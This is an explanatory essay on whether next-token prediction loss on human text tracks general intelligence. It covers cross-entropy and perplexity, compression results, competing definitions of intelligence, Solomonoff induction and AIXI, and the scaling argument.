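# Is next-token prediction loss on human text a good proxy for general intelligence?

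## What does next-token loss measure, and what would make it a good proxy?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers train it on a large amount of human writing, adjusting it to give higher probability to the words people actually wrote. The next-token loss measures how well this training is working. Some researchers hold that the lower a model's loss on human text, the more generally intelligent the model is.

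*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) traces the idea to late-1990s work on data compression, which is prediction in another form. Some of the researchers it cites treat compression and intelligence as fundamentally the same thing.

Forecasters have a practical reason to hope that next-token loss is a good proxy for general intelligence. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that anyone who says AI is improving exponentially, or hitting a wall, is making a claim about a quantity. Such a claim needs a scale. The usual scales are benchmark scores, which measure how well models do on fixed sets of test tasks. These scores stop at 100%, and researchers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones, so a long trend has to combine scores from different benchmarks. The loss needs no test questions or marking scheme, and it works for weak and strong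 models alike. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* that it also falls along smooth curves as developers increase computing power, data and model size. If the loss were a good proxy, forecasters could extend such a curve to predict the intelligence of models that nobody has built yet.

### From one token to an average

A token is the unit of text that the model predicts: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token the model produces a probability distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. The text then reveals which token came next. The cost at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to that token. The next-token loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss on the next token) is the average cost over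 a corpus, the body of text on which someone measures it:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log q(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and q is the model's probability. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The total is 6 bits, so the average loss is 2 bits per token.

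The same result can be expressed as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Training software often uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. A loss of 2 bits is about 1.39 nats, and the perplexity, now calculated with e instead of 2, is still 4.

Because the loss is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.99, the loss on that token is about 0.014 bits, and if it gave 0.001, the loss is almost 10 bits. The average weights all tokens equally, regardless of their importance, so the "of" in a stock phrase counts as much as the last digit of a long calculation.

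Loss per token isn't directly comparable between models that cut text into tokens differently. Suppose the three tokens above cover 12 characters, and a second model cuts the same 12 characters into six tokens, with a loss of 1 bit on each. Its loss per token is half the first model's 2 bits, but each model's total loss on the text is 6 bits. Dividing that total by the number of characters gives both models the same result, 0.5 bits per character. Huang and colleagues used this measure to compare 31 models from different organisations. They gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because a model predicts better with more context. They also kept their main comparison to base models, which developers have trained only to predict the next token. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, fits the model to questions and answers, so its probabilities for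 arbitrary text mean less.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, if writers continue "She tossed the coin and it came up" with "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, a model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 1 bit on that word, and no model can do better. A model that gives "heads" 3/4 and "tails" 1/4 has a loss of about 0.42 bits when the word is "heads" and 2 bits when it is "tails", an average of about 1.21. The extra 0.21 bits come from the model's wrong probabilities.

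Information theory has names for these parts. Entropy is the average cost under the true probabilities, here 1 bit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra cost of using the model's probabilities in their place, here 0.21 bits. For a true distribution p and a model q:

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026). The entropy depends only on the text, so researchers call it the irreducible loss and call the KL divergence the reducible loss. Larger models and more training data lower only the reducible loss, because the irreducible loss depends on the task alone, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026).

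The split between reducible and irreducible loss also applies outside language and thought. Physicists use the same equations for models that generate jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions, as in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026). On human text, the reducible loss measures how closely a model's probabilities match the habits of the people who wrote it.

The floor, which is the entropy of human text, is hard to estimate because nobody knows the text's true probabilities. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) states that a model's loss alone does not show how much of it is irreducible, and that estimating this requires human involvement. Henighan and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of models of many sizes and took the level at which it flattens as an estimate of the entropy. This assumes that an infinitely large transformer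 (the standard design for language models) with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution exactly. For small images, the method gave floors of about 3.1 nats per token at 8 × 8 pixels and 2.2 at 32 × 32. For language, the fitted curve had no floor, and they wrote in 2020 that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate.

The floor also varies within English, depending on the corpus and how much context the predictor sees. More preceding text can only lower the entropy of the next token or leave it unchanged. Standard contracts repeat one another more than poems do, so a loss of 2 bits per token might be poor on contracts and excellent on poems.

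### The loss as the length of a file

A model that predicts text can also compress it, using a method called arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each token, narrows it to a slice whose share of the current interval equals the probability the model gave that token. In the three-token example, the interval shrinks to a half, then to a quarter of that, then to an eighth of that, leaving a width of 1/64. Identifying a slice of that width takes about 6 binary digits, which matches the total loss of 6 bits. A receiver with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly. In the ideal case, the compressed file exceeds the total loss by less than two bits, however long the text is, according to the formula in Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The compressed size therefore depends almost entirely on how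 good the predictions are. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes the same point.

Delétang and colleagues tried this on the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia. The compression program gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size. Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reduced it to 8.9%. But the receiver also needs the model, and counting its parameters as part of the file brings the total to about 14 times the original size. The model's size becomes negligible only when the text is far longer.

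### Three meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence is defined much less exactly than next-token loss. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) offers one definition, distilled from ten others, most of them from psychologists: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives signals back, so the definition can cover a dog or a robot as well as a person. The paper also expresses the definition as a formula.

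Others define general intelligence as breadth of tested abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar for artificial general intelligence at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, each worth 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, though newer models have overtaken both. GPT-5's scores were uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

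*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone shows little about the system's ability to learn. Chollet therefore judges a system by how much skill it gains from limited experience on tasks nobody prepared it for.

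In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, Chollet's learning efficiency, and a Google DeepMind scheme that grades systems by performance. He argues that these don't measure the same thing: "They are three quantities." He also checked several families of definitions against the argument that current systems are already generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance-based family supported it. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the exercise illustrates a real disagreement between definitions but doesn't measure it.

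The definition of next-token loss includes no goals, test scores, or measure of how much text the model trained on, so it matches none of these definitions of intelligence. Two models could reach the same loss even if one trained on a thousand times more text than the other. On Chollet's view they would be far from equally intelligent, but someone who cares only about what the finished models can do might see no difference. Any link between the loss and intelligence needs support from argument or evidence, and the loss may be a fair proxy for intelligence under one definition and a bad one under another.

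### Four tests of a proxy

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Psychologists have used proxies for intelligence for more than a century. According to Legg and Hutter, a good intelligence test should give about the same result each time, agree with other signs of intelligence, and predict other outcomes, such as later performance at school. Next-token loss meets the first requirement because the same model gets the same loss on the same text. The other requirements are harder to meet, and for forecasting they amount to four tests: ranking, equal steps, range and optimisation.

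If loss is a good proxy for general intelligence, then at a minimum, the model with the lower loss should be the more capable of any two. A proxy can seem to pass this test across a wide range and fail within a narrow one. Across a whole primary school, children with bigger shoes read better because feet and reading both develop with age, but within one class of eight-year-olds, shoe size barely predicts reading ability. Computing power could have the same effect on language models as age has on the children. A model trained with a thousand times more of it will usually have both a lower loss and higher benchmark scores, so agreement across a very wide spread of models is weak evidence. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing power is a stricter test.

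It is also hard to say which ranking of models is correct. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which stem from Chollet's work, with results on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. A model that was ahead on one was not necessarily ahead on the other. They recommend measuring a model's average performance across a wide range of tasks instead of searching for an inner quantity called intelligence. Huang and colleagues do a rough version of this when they use average benchmark scores as a surrogate for intelligence.

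Choosing between two models requires only a correct ranking. Measuring how fast AI is improving also requires that a given drop in loss mean a comparable gain in ability anywhere on the scale. Celsius works this way for temperature, since each degree is the same increase. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness gives only the order of minerals. It puts corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the difference in hardness between them is far larger than between most neighbours lower down. Lewis argues that every existing measure of AI capability is closer to the Mohs scale, and that the true quantity may be a "funhouse-mirror reflection" of whatever researchers measured. The forum essay *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* favours tracking particular milestones over combining them into one number.

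A drop of 0.1 bits per token always multiplies the typical probability of the true token (its geometric mean) by about 1.07, whether the loss started at 3 bits or at 2. Ability may not improve as regularly. Henighan and colleagues found that as image-generating models grew, their loss approached its floor and the curve flattened. But when the models were trained further to recognise what the images showed, the larger ones kept improving at recognition at a steady rate. Some of what matters most for ability may therefore lie in the last small fraction of the loss. The experiment used 32 × 32 pixel images, and it leaves open whether text behaves the same way.

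A proxy has to keep working beyond the values at which someone checked it. A spring scale that is accurate up to five kilograms can be wrong at fifty, because the spring cannot stretch any further. Forecasters face this problem because all the evidence on loss and ability comes from existing models, while they want to predict the abilities of future ones. Loss also has a lower limit, its irreducible part. A model that matched human writing exactly would reach that limit, and further gains in ability could not lower its loss on that text.

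Finally, a good proxy should stay accurate when people optimise for it. The number of steps a person walks in a day is a fair sign of fitness, but if an employer pays a bonus for steps, some staff will shake their pedometers to raise the count. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law, and it is a serious problem for benchmarks. Huang and colleagues cite a case in which extra training on multiple-choice questions raised a model's results on multiple-choice benchmarks by more than 10 points but left its results on a general question-answering benchmark unchanged. Chollet reports the same effect on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

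Developers train every base model to lower next-token loss, so how good a proxy it is depends heavily on how they lower it. A model that had memorised the test corpus would have a loss near zero on it, even if it had no other ability. Without any cheating, a model can still do better on one kind of data and worse on others. Delétang and colleagues trained three small models on part of Wikipedia and used them to compress other kinds of data. The largest, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia best of the three, to 17.0% of its size, well ahead of gzip. But it was the worst of the three on images and recorded speech, inflating both to more than twice their size. Llama 2, which was trained on far broader text, reduced the same speech to 23.1%, but it was also some two thousand times larger, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of size.

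## What ties sequence prediction to universal intelligence?

Intelligence tests have long included sequence prediction. A typical question gives the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next one. Most people answer 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter argue that IQ tests therefore reward people for applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Some researchers have built tests for machines on the same idea. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes one by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, which is based on predicting sequences and grades their difficulty by the length of the shortest program that generates them.

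In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned Occam's razor into a complete method of prediction. Later researchers built a theory of intelligent action on this method, and that theory is the main formal reason to think good prediction and general intelligence are linked.

### The ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction starts with a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Given a sequence of symbols, the method considers every program whose output begins with that sequence. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that a symbol comes next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with that symbol. Once the next symbol is known, the method discards the programs that output a different one and repeats the calculation with the rest.

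Suppose the sequence so far is 0101, and only three programs on some toy computer produce it. A 5-bit program repeats 01 forever, an 8-bit program prints 0101 and then only zeros, and another 8-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. Their weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 to 1 to 1. The first two programs continue with 0 and have 9/10 of the total weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 0.9.

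If the true rule is the repeating one, the next symbol is 0, which rules out the program that prints ones. The symbol after that is 1, to which the method gives a probability of 8/9. That symbol rules out the program that prints zeros, so every later prediction is certain and correct. The losses on the two uncertain symbols are about 0.15 and 0.17 bits, a total of 0.32 bits over the infinite future. This total equals minus the base-2 logarithm of 0.8, the true program's initial share of the weight.

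The same reasoning gives a general bound. If the true program is K bits long, it starts with a weight of 2^(−K), and the total loss can't exceed K bits however long the sequence runs. For a source with some randomness in it, the bound applies to the excess loss, which is the loss above that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities. For a sequence x from a source μ:

total loss of the ideal predictor on x ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

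μ(x) is the probability the source assigns to the whole sequence x, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The bound may also include a small constant, depending on how the method is set up. Take a biased coin that lands heads three times in four. Even someone who knows the bias has an average loss of about 0.81 bits per toss. If a program describing the coin takes 50 bits, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most 50 bits more than that person's over any number of tosses. Over a million tosses, the excess averages at most 0.00005 bits per toss.

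*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein et al., 2024) illustrates this with a simulation of a moving fluid. If the shortest program for the simulation is N bits long, Solomonoff's method makes fewer than N errors and then predicts the rest of the output perfectly. The method follows the majority of programs by weight, so each error eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The true program's share of the weight therefore at least doubles with each error, which can happen only a limited number of times because the share can't exceed 100%.

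In universal prediction, a single method with no knowledge of the subject does nearly as well as the best computable predictor on any computable source. No computer can run this method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, some run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can identify them. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable for the same reason.

### From predicting to acting

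Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which the previous section gave in words, concerns an agent that acts. The agent, which they write as π, takes turns with an environment μ. In each round it receives an observation and a reward, a number that stands for how well it is doing, and then chooses an action. They define its universal intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

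E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those that behave randomly, and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is Solomonoff's weighting, applied to environments instead of sequences. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe counts 32,768 times as much as one that takes 20.

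The sum favours agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a high V in the chess environment and a low one almost everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program gains a little in a huge number of environments. They are less sure about people, but suggest that our universal intelligence might not be especially high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses. This may seem strange to anyone who uses "general intelligence" to mean competence at the things people do.

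The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter devised before the definition. AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner. The predictor takes the history of actions, observations and rewards, finds the environments consistent with it, and weights each by its simplicity. The planner then works out what each possible sequence of future actions would lead to in every remaining environment, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. After the environment responds, AIXI updates its weights and plans again.

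The connection between prediction and intelligence is clearest in AIXI, because its planner only searches through consequences and so depends on predicting them well. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that AIXI can satisfy goals better than other agents because it predicts the effects of its actions more accurately.

AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, is impossible to build, and its planning adds an enormous search. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) reports a prototype test that estimates the measure, and applies the test to several artificial agents. *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) notes that the definition of universal intelligence presupposes a reward specified from outside, and proposes a replacement.

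### Compression as a test of intelligence

If short programs predict best, the ability to find short descriptions might be a sign of intelligence. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence, arguing that predicting what people write takes knowledge of language and the world. In 2006 Hutter launched a prize for compressing an excerpt of the English Wikipedia. The prize now uses the same billion-byte file that Delétang and colleagues used in the experiment described earlier.

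The prize counts the combined size of the decompressor and the compressed file. Otherwise, an entrant could store the whole excerpt inside the decompressor and win with an almost empty compressed file. The combined size is the length of a program that prints the text, so it can never be less than the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest such program, and better entries come closer to that limit.

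Next-token loss leaves out the size of the model. Llama 2 compressed the Wikipedia file much further than gzip did, but its parameters took up far more space than the original file. At the rates given earlier, Llama 2 and its output would together be smaller than gzip's output only on a corpus of more than about 60 billion bytes. Llama 2 would therefore have no chance of winning the prize. This does not show that it predicts badly, because a billion bytes is too little text to offset the size of such a large model.

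Developers guard against a model that simply stores the text by measuring its loss on text they kept out of its training. This works well if the text is new to the model, but a web-scale corpus contains many copies and near-copies. The Hutter Prize's rule also guards against storing the text, and it doesn't require checking that the text is new.

### What changes between AIXI and a language model

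Getting from AIXI to a language model with low loss on human text requires dropping the planner, choosing a particular universal computer for measuring program length, replacing the universal mixture of all computable sources with a human corpus, and replacing the infinite sum over programs with a network trained on finite data. The theorems do not automatically carry over after any of these steps.

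### Prediction without planning

The playground slide example in Legg and Hutter's paper shows why prediction alone is not enough for a high score. In each round, an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and collects a larger reward. Rewards halve from one round to the next. Resting in the first two rounds earns 1/32 and then 1/64, a total of about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0 and then 1/4. An agent could predict every reward perfectly and still stay at the bottom if it always chose the action with the best immediate reward, because it has to look two rounds ahead to do better.

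AIXI predicts what will happen if it takes a certain action, while a language model trained on human text predicts what a person would write next. Asked to continue the record of a chess game between beginners, an ideal text predictor gives a high probability to the moves beginners make, including blunders. The model may have the knowledge needed to play better, but using it to play better would not lower its next-token loss.

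One response, which Gamez gives in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, is that intelligence consists in predicting, and that success in acting depends on too many other things. He imagines two agents who want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and work out the same plan, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A measure based on reward gives the stronger agent a higher score, although the two are equally intelligent. He also observes that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix highly rewarding, and that success at these goals has very little to do with IQ. An artificial system could also raise its own reward variable directly, without doing anything in the world.

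Gamez therefore measures an agent by its predictions about its own future internal states, such as the readings of its sensors. He scores each prediction by how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual ones, from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for an exact match, and adds up the scores over all the situations the agent can tell apart. Since a simple environment is easy to predict, he multiplies the sum by a measure of the predictions' complexity, which he estimates by compressing them. He also corrects for similarity when the agent works in several environments. If two are nearly identical, he roughly halves their combined score, so the agent gets little extra credit for the second. Gamez calls the result crystallized intelligence and its rate of change fluid intelligence.

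He tried the measure on a simulated agent with four sensors in a maze. The agent predicted what its sensors would register after each move, and its score changed as it explored. *P* (Gamez, 2025) develops the proposal further and reports two experiments, one with an agent in a virtual maze and one with an agent that predicts time-series data. These experiments show that the score can be computed for small systems, but they do not test the underlying hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. Testing it would require comparing the scores with other signs of intelligence across many different agents.

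Gamez also identifies a flaw in his measure. A system could create many internal counters, each rising by 1 at every step, and predict them all correctly. The complexity correction would keep the credit for each counter small, but the total could still be large. He suggests including only internal states connected to the environment.

Even if Gamez is right about intelligence, it is unclear whether next-token loss would be a good substitute for his measure. His measure adds up accuracy over different environments, and text is only one kind of environment, although an unusually varied one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) mentions evidence that predictive ability correlates with IQ scores, but it also describes defining intelligence as prediction as controversial, because prediction alone does not easily explain the importance of intelligent behaviour. This objection seems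 right to the extent that "general intelligence" means the ability to get things done. A system that predicted every consequence of every plan without ever choosing a plan would be useful to someone who did choose, but it would not achieve any goals itself.

### The choice of computer

Program length depends on the programming language. A rule that takes one instruction on one computer may take a thousand on another, so Solomonoff's weights, and Legg and Hutter's, depend on the universal computer chosen as the reference machine. This choice has a limited effect on prediction because any universal computer can simulate any other using a fixed translation program. Changing the machine therefore adds at most the length of that program, in bits, to the complexity of every source and to the bound on the total excess loss. Legg and Hutter expect the translation program to be short for reasonable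 machines.

The choice of reference machine can be disastrous for an agent that acts. Suppose that on some machine a very short program describes a world in which any action except sitting still leads to zero reward forever. An agent that uses this machine starts out almost certain that it lives in such a world, so it sits still. Sitting still never tests that belief, so the agent may keep doing it even in a world full of easy rewards. A predictor doesn't face this danger because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

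Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter made this kind of argument in a 2015 paper on bad universal priors, and Bennett starts his own theory from it. AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if whoever measures its intelligence uses the same reference machine as AIXI. If they use a different one, AIXI may score badly. Leike and Hutter concluded, in a sentence Bennett quotes, "This undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI."

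The theory therefore supports a universal standard of prediction much more firmly than a universal standard of intelligence. Two researchers who define Υ with different reference machines could disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent, so anyone validating next-token loss against Υ would first have to specify which version they were using.

### Human text in place of every computable source

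Training a network to minimise its loss pushes its probabilities toward the distribution of the training data. The network therefore approximates Solomonoff's predictor if its data come from randomly chosen programs. If it is trained on human text, it approximates people's writing instead, and the guarantee about all computable sources no longer applies.

Part of the theory still applies, however. A corpus is a mixture of many sources, such as recipes, court judgments and computer code, and at the start of a document the model doesn't know which source it is reading. The best possible predictor would treat each source as a hypothesis and update its confidence in each as the document goes on, much as Solomonoff's method does with programs. Here, though, its initial confidence in each source would depend on how often people write that kind of text. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large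 language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples in their input could be interpreted as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they do not test this on language models.

They also see one advantage in human data: books, code and online conversations are much closer to the tasks people care about than the output of random programs is. A random program could in principle print a picture of a cow or the works of Shakespeare, but the chance is vanishingly small. The next section covers whether human data is close enough to those tasks for a good text predictor to need general ability, and the effect of the choice of corpus comes later.

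A model trained on text might also predict other kinds of data well. Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind trained mainly on text. They used its predictions to compress patches of photographs and recordings of speech, and compared the results with those of PNG and FLAC, file formats designed for images and sound.

| Data | Chinchilla 70B | Specialised format |
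|---|---|---|
| Photograph patches (ImageNet) | 43.4% of raw size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech (LibriSpeech) | 16.4% of raw size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

These figures leave out the size of the model, which at two bytes per parameter would be about 140 billion bytes. Even so, it is surprising that a model trained mainly on text found regularities in pixels and sound waves that the specialised formats missed.

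These compression results may be weak evidence of general intelligence. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a sound wave usually continues smoothly from one moment to the next, so a predictor can exploit these patterns without recognising any objects in a photograph or words in a recording. PNG and FLAC are also modest baselines, since their designers wanted small programs that run quickly on ordinary computers. The much smaller models that the same researchers trained only on Wikipedia enlarged images and speech instead of compressing them. Training on text therefore does not automatically give a model the ability to transfer, and as with Llama 2, it is unclear how much of Chinchilla's performance comes from its size and how much from its broader data.

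### An infinite vote and a finite network

The bound on Solomonoff's predictor holds for sequences of any length, but it is only informative when the sequence is long compared with the complexity of the source. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe the source of human text, which includes the people who write it and much of what they write about. If it took a trillion bits, the bound would allow a trillion bits of excess loss. That is 1 bit per token over a corpus of a trillion tokens, which is too loose to be much help when a model's total loss may be only 2 or 3 bits per token.

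The bound also concerns the total loss from the first symbol onward, including the loss while the model is still learning. The next-token loss that developers report comes from a trained model, so it leaves out the mistakes the model made during training. To include them, a sender and receiver can train identical models on the text as it arrives. Nobody then has to transmit the parameters, and the length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. This sum would be closer than the usual loss to Solomonoff's quantity and to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

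Above all, the theorem applies to a predictor that considers every program, which a trained network does not do. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a network trained on the output of random programs would converge to Solomonoff's predictor if it had unlimited data, enough capacity to represent that predictor, and a training method able to find it. They call the capacity and training assumptions unrealistic.

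To test this in practice, they generated random programs in a tiny programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each, to predict these outputs, using 500,000 training steps of 128 sequences each. They also trained networks on two other families of data: sequences from random sources with limited memory, and fifteen algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The main score was the total excess loss over a sequence, which is the quantity that Solomonoff's bound limits.

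A known method predicts the limited-memory sources as well as possible. The largest transformer matched it, which suggests that the network had learned to weigh the possible sources according to the theory. Nobody can compute the ideal score on the random programs, so the researchers used an upper limit on it, based on the length of the program that produced each sequence. All the networks did better than this limit, but the researchers acknowledge that it was loose, so we don't know how far the networks were from the ideal. Larger networks generally had lower excess loss, and excess loss was higher on sequences from longer programs, as expected from the theory.

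Transformers trained only on random programs did somewhat better than chance on the algorithmic tasks, which they had never seen. Learning to predict one thing therefore made them better at another, although the researchers describe the increase in accuracy as small. When the researchers lengthened the sequences from 256 symbols to 1,024, the transformers trained on the limited-memory sources and on the algorithmic tasks performed worse. LSTMs, an older network design that reads one symbol at a time, coped better with the longer limited-memory sequences. Solomonoff's predictor is interesting because it gets better as a sequence goes on, and a network that gets worse beyond its training length lacks that property.

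Universality is quite a weak property. Grau-Moya and colleagues got 137 times as many interesting programs by changing the probabilities with which they drew them. They prove that a prior remains universal under almost any such change, as long as every program keeps some chance of being drawn. Two universal predictors can therefore behave very differently over any realistic period of observation. What a network predicts well after a realistic amount of training depends mostly on its design and its data, which the theory of universal prediction barely addresses.

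### Is the shortest explanation the best one?

The arguments so far assume Occam's razor, but Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that it is the wrong principle. He defines the weakness of a hypothesis as the number of possible statements consistent with it, so a weak hypothesis rules out little. Short hypotheses are often weak but need not be. His example is "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out almost everything. He recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that accounts for the known examples.

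Bennett's proof runs roughly as follows. A learner has the examples of a small task and wants a hypothesis that also works on a larger task containing it. Each extra statement a hypothesis allows doubles the number of possible tasks it fits, so if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that allows the most statements, has the best chance of fitting the larger task. Bennett then constructs a case in which the shortest hypothesis is not the weakest, which shows that choosing the shortest is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best chance of success.

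He also ran an experiment on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem had 4 bits of input and 4 of output, so it had 16 correct strings. A program was given some of these strings and formed two hypotheses, the weakest and the shortest. It then used each hypothesis to reconstruct all 16.

| Operation | Strings seen | Full success, weakest | Full success, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
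| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarises this as an advantage of between 1.1 and 5 times. The factor of 5 comes from comparing success rates of 5% and 1%, where both methods nearly always failed. The results with 14 strings, where the weakest hypothesis succeeded two to three times as often, are better evidence.

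Bennett's proof depends heavily on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Solomonoff's weighting assumes instead that sources with short descriptions are more common. If Solomonoff's assumption is right, preferring short hypotheses has an advantage that Bennett's assumption rules out. Neither assumption follows from the mathematics, and results on 16 strings of binary arithmetic can't show which is closer to the truth. Bennett's experiment also measures length by the number of basic statements in a hypothesis, which is related to the length of a program on a universal computer but not the same.

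Even if Bennett is right, his argument counts less against next-token loss than against the Hutter Prize. Solomonoff's method averages over all the programs that fit the data, so a group of longer programs can outweigh the shortest one. Loss on new text also doesn't measure the length of any hypothesis. If a weaker hypothesis generalises better to that text, the model that uses it will have the lower loss.

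Bennett suggests that language models may be so prone to fabrication and inconsistency because developers train them only to minimise loss and not to maximise weakness. He did not test this on a neural network, and he leaves how to maximise weakness in one to future research.

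## Would predicting human text well take general ability?

The theory of universal prediction gives no guarantee about a network trained on human writing, but there is a more direct reason to expect general ability from one. People use much of what they know when they write, so a program that predicted their writing perfectly would seem to need the same knowledge and skills. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, splits this argument into four claims:

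1. Developers can keep lowering the next-token loss by adding computing power and data, without any new ideas.
2. The loss may keep falling until it is close to the irreducible loss.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in a large corpus would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The drops in loss that developers can afford make models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist is a blogger who had run a chatbot on one language model after another and read tens of thousands of samples of their writing. He accepts the argument up to the claim about human abilities, but doubts that affordable drops in loss buy much. If a noticeably smarter model needs ten times as much computing power, the argument matters for forecasts. If it needs 10^100 times as much, the other claims could all be true and nobody would ever see the result. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, and Leo Gao, a researcher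 at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, had already made roughly the same argument.

### What remains to learn as the loss falls

Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, calls his version the pretraining thesis, after pretraining, the stage at which developers train a model to predict raw text. What people write depends on logic, on cause and effect, and on facts about the world. Simple statistics are enough to predict some of it, but once a model has learned those, it can lower its loss further only by learning something harder. Gwern gives a rough guide to the order:

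| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near one another |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to make sense |
| 1–2 | Pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |

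Near the bottom of the table, glaring mistakes add very little to the loss. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because "she likes sweet things". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability has a loss of 1 bit on that word, while one that connects the pronoun with the name has almost none. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimates that rarer mistakes, such as describing someone as alive ten sentences after their death, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

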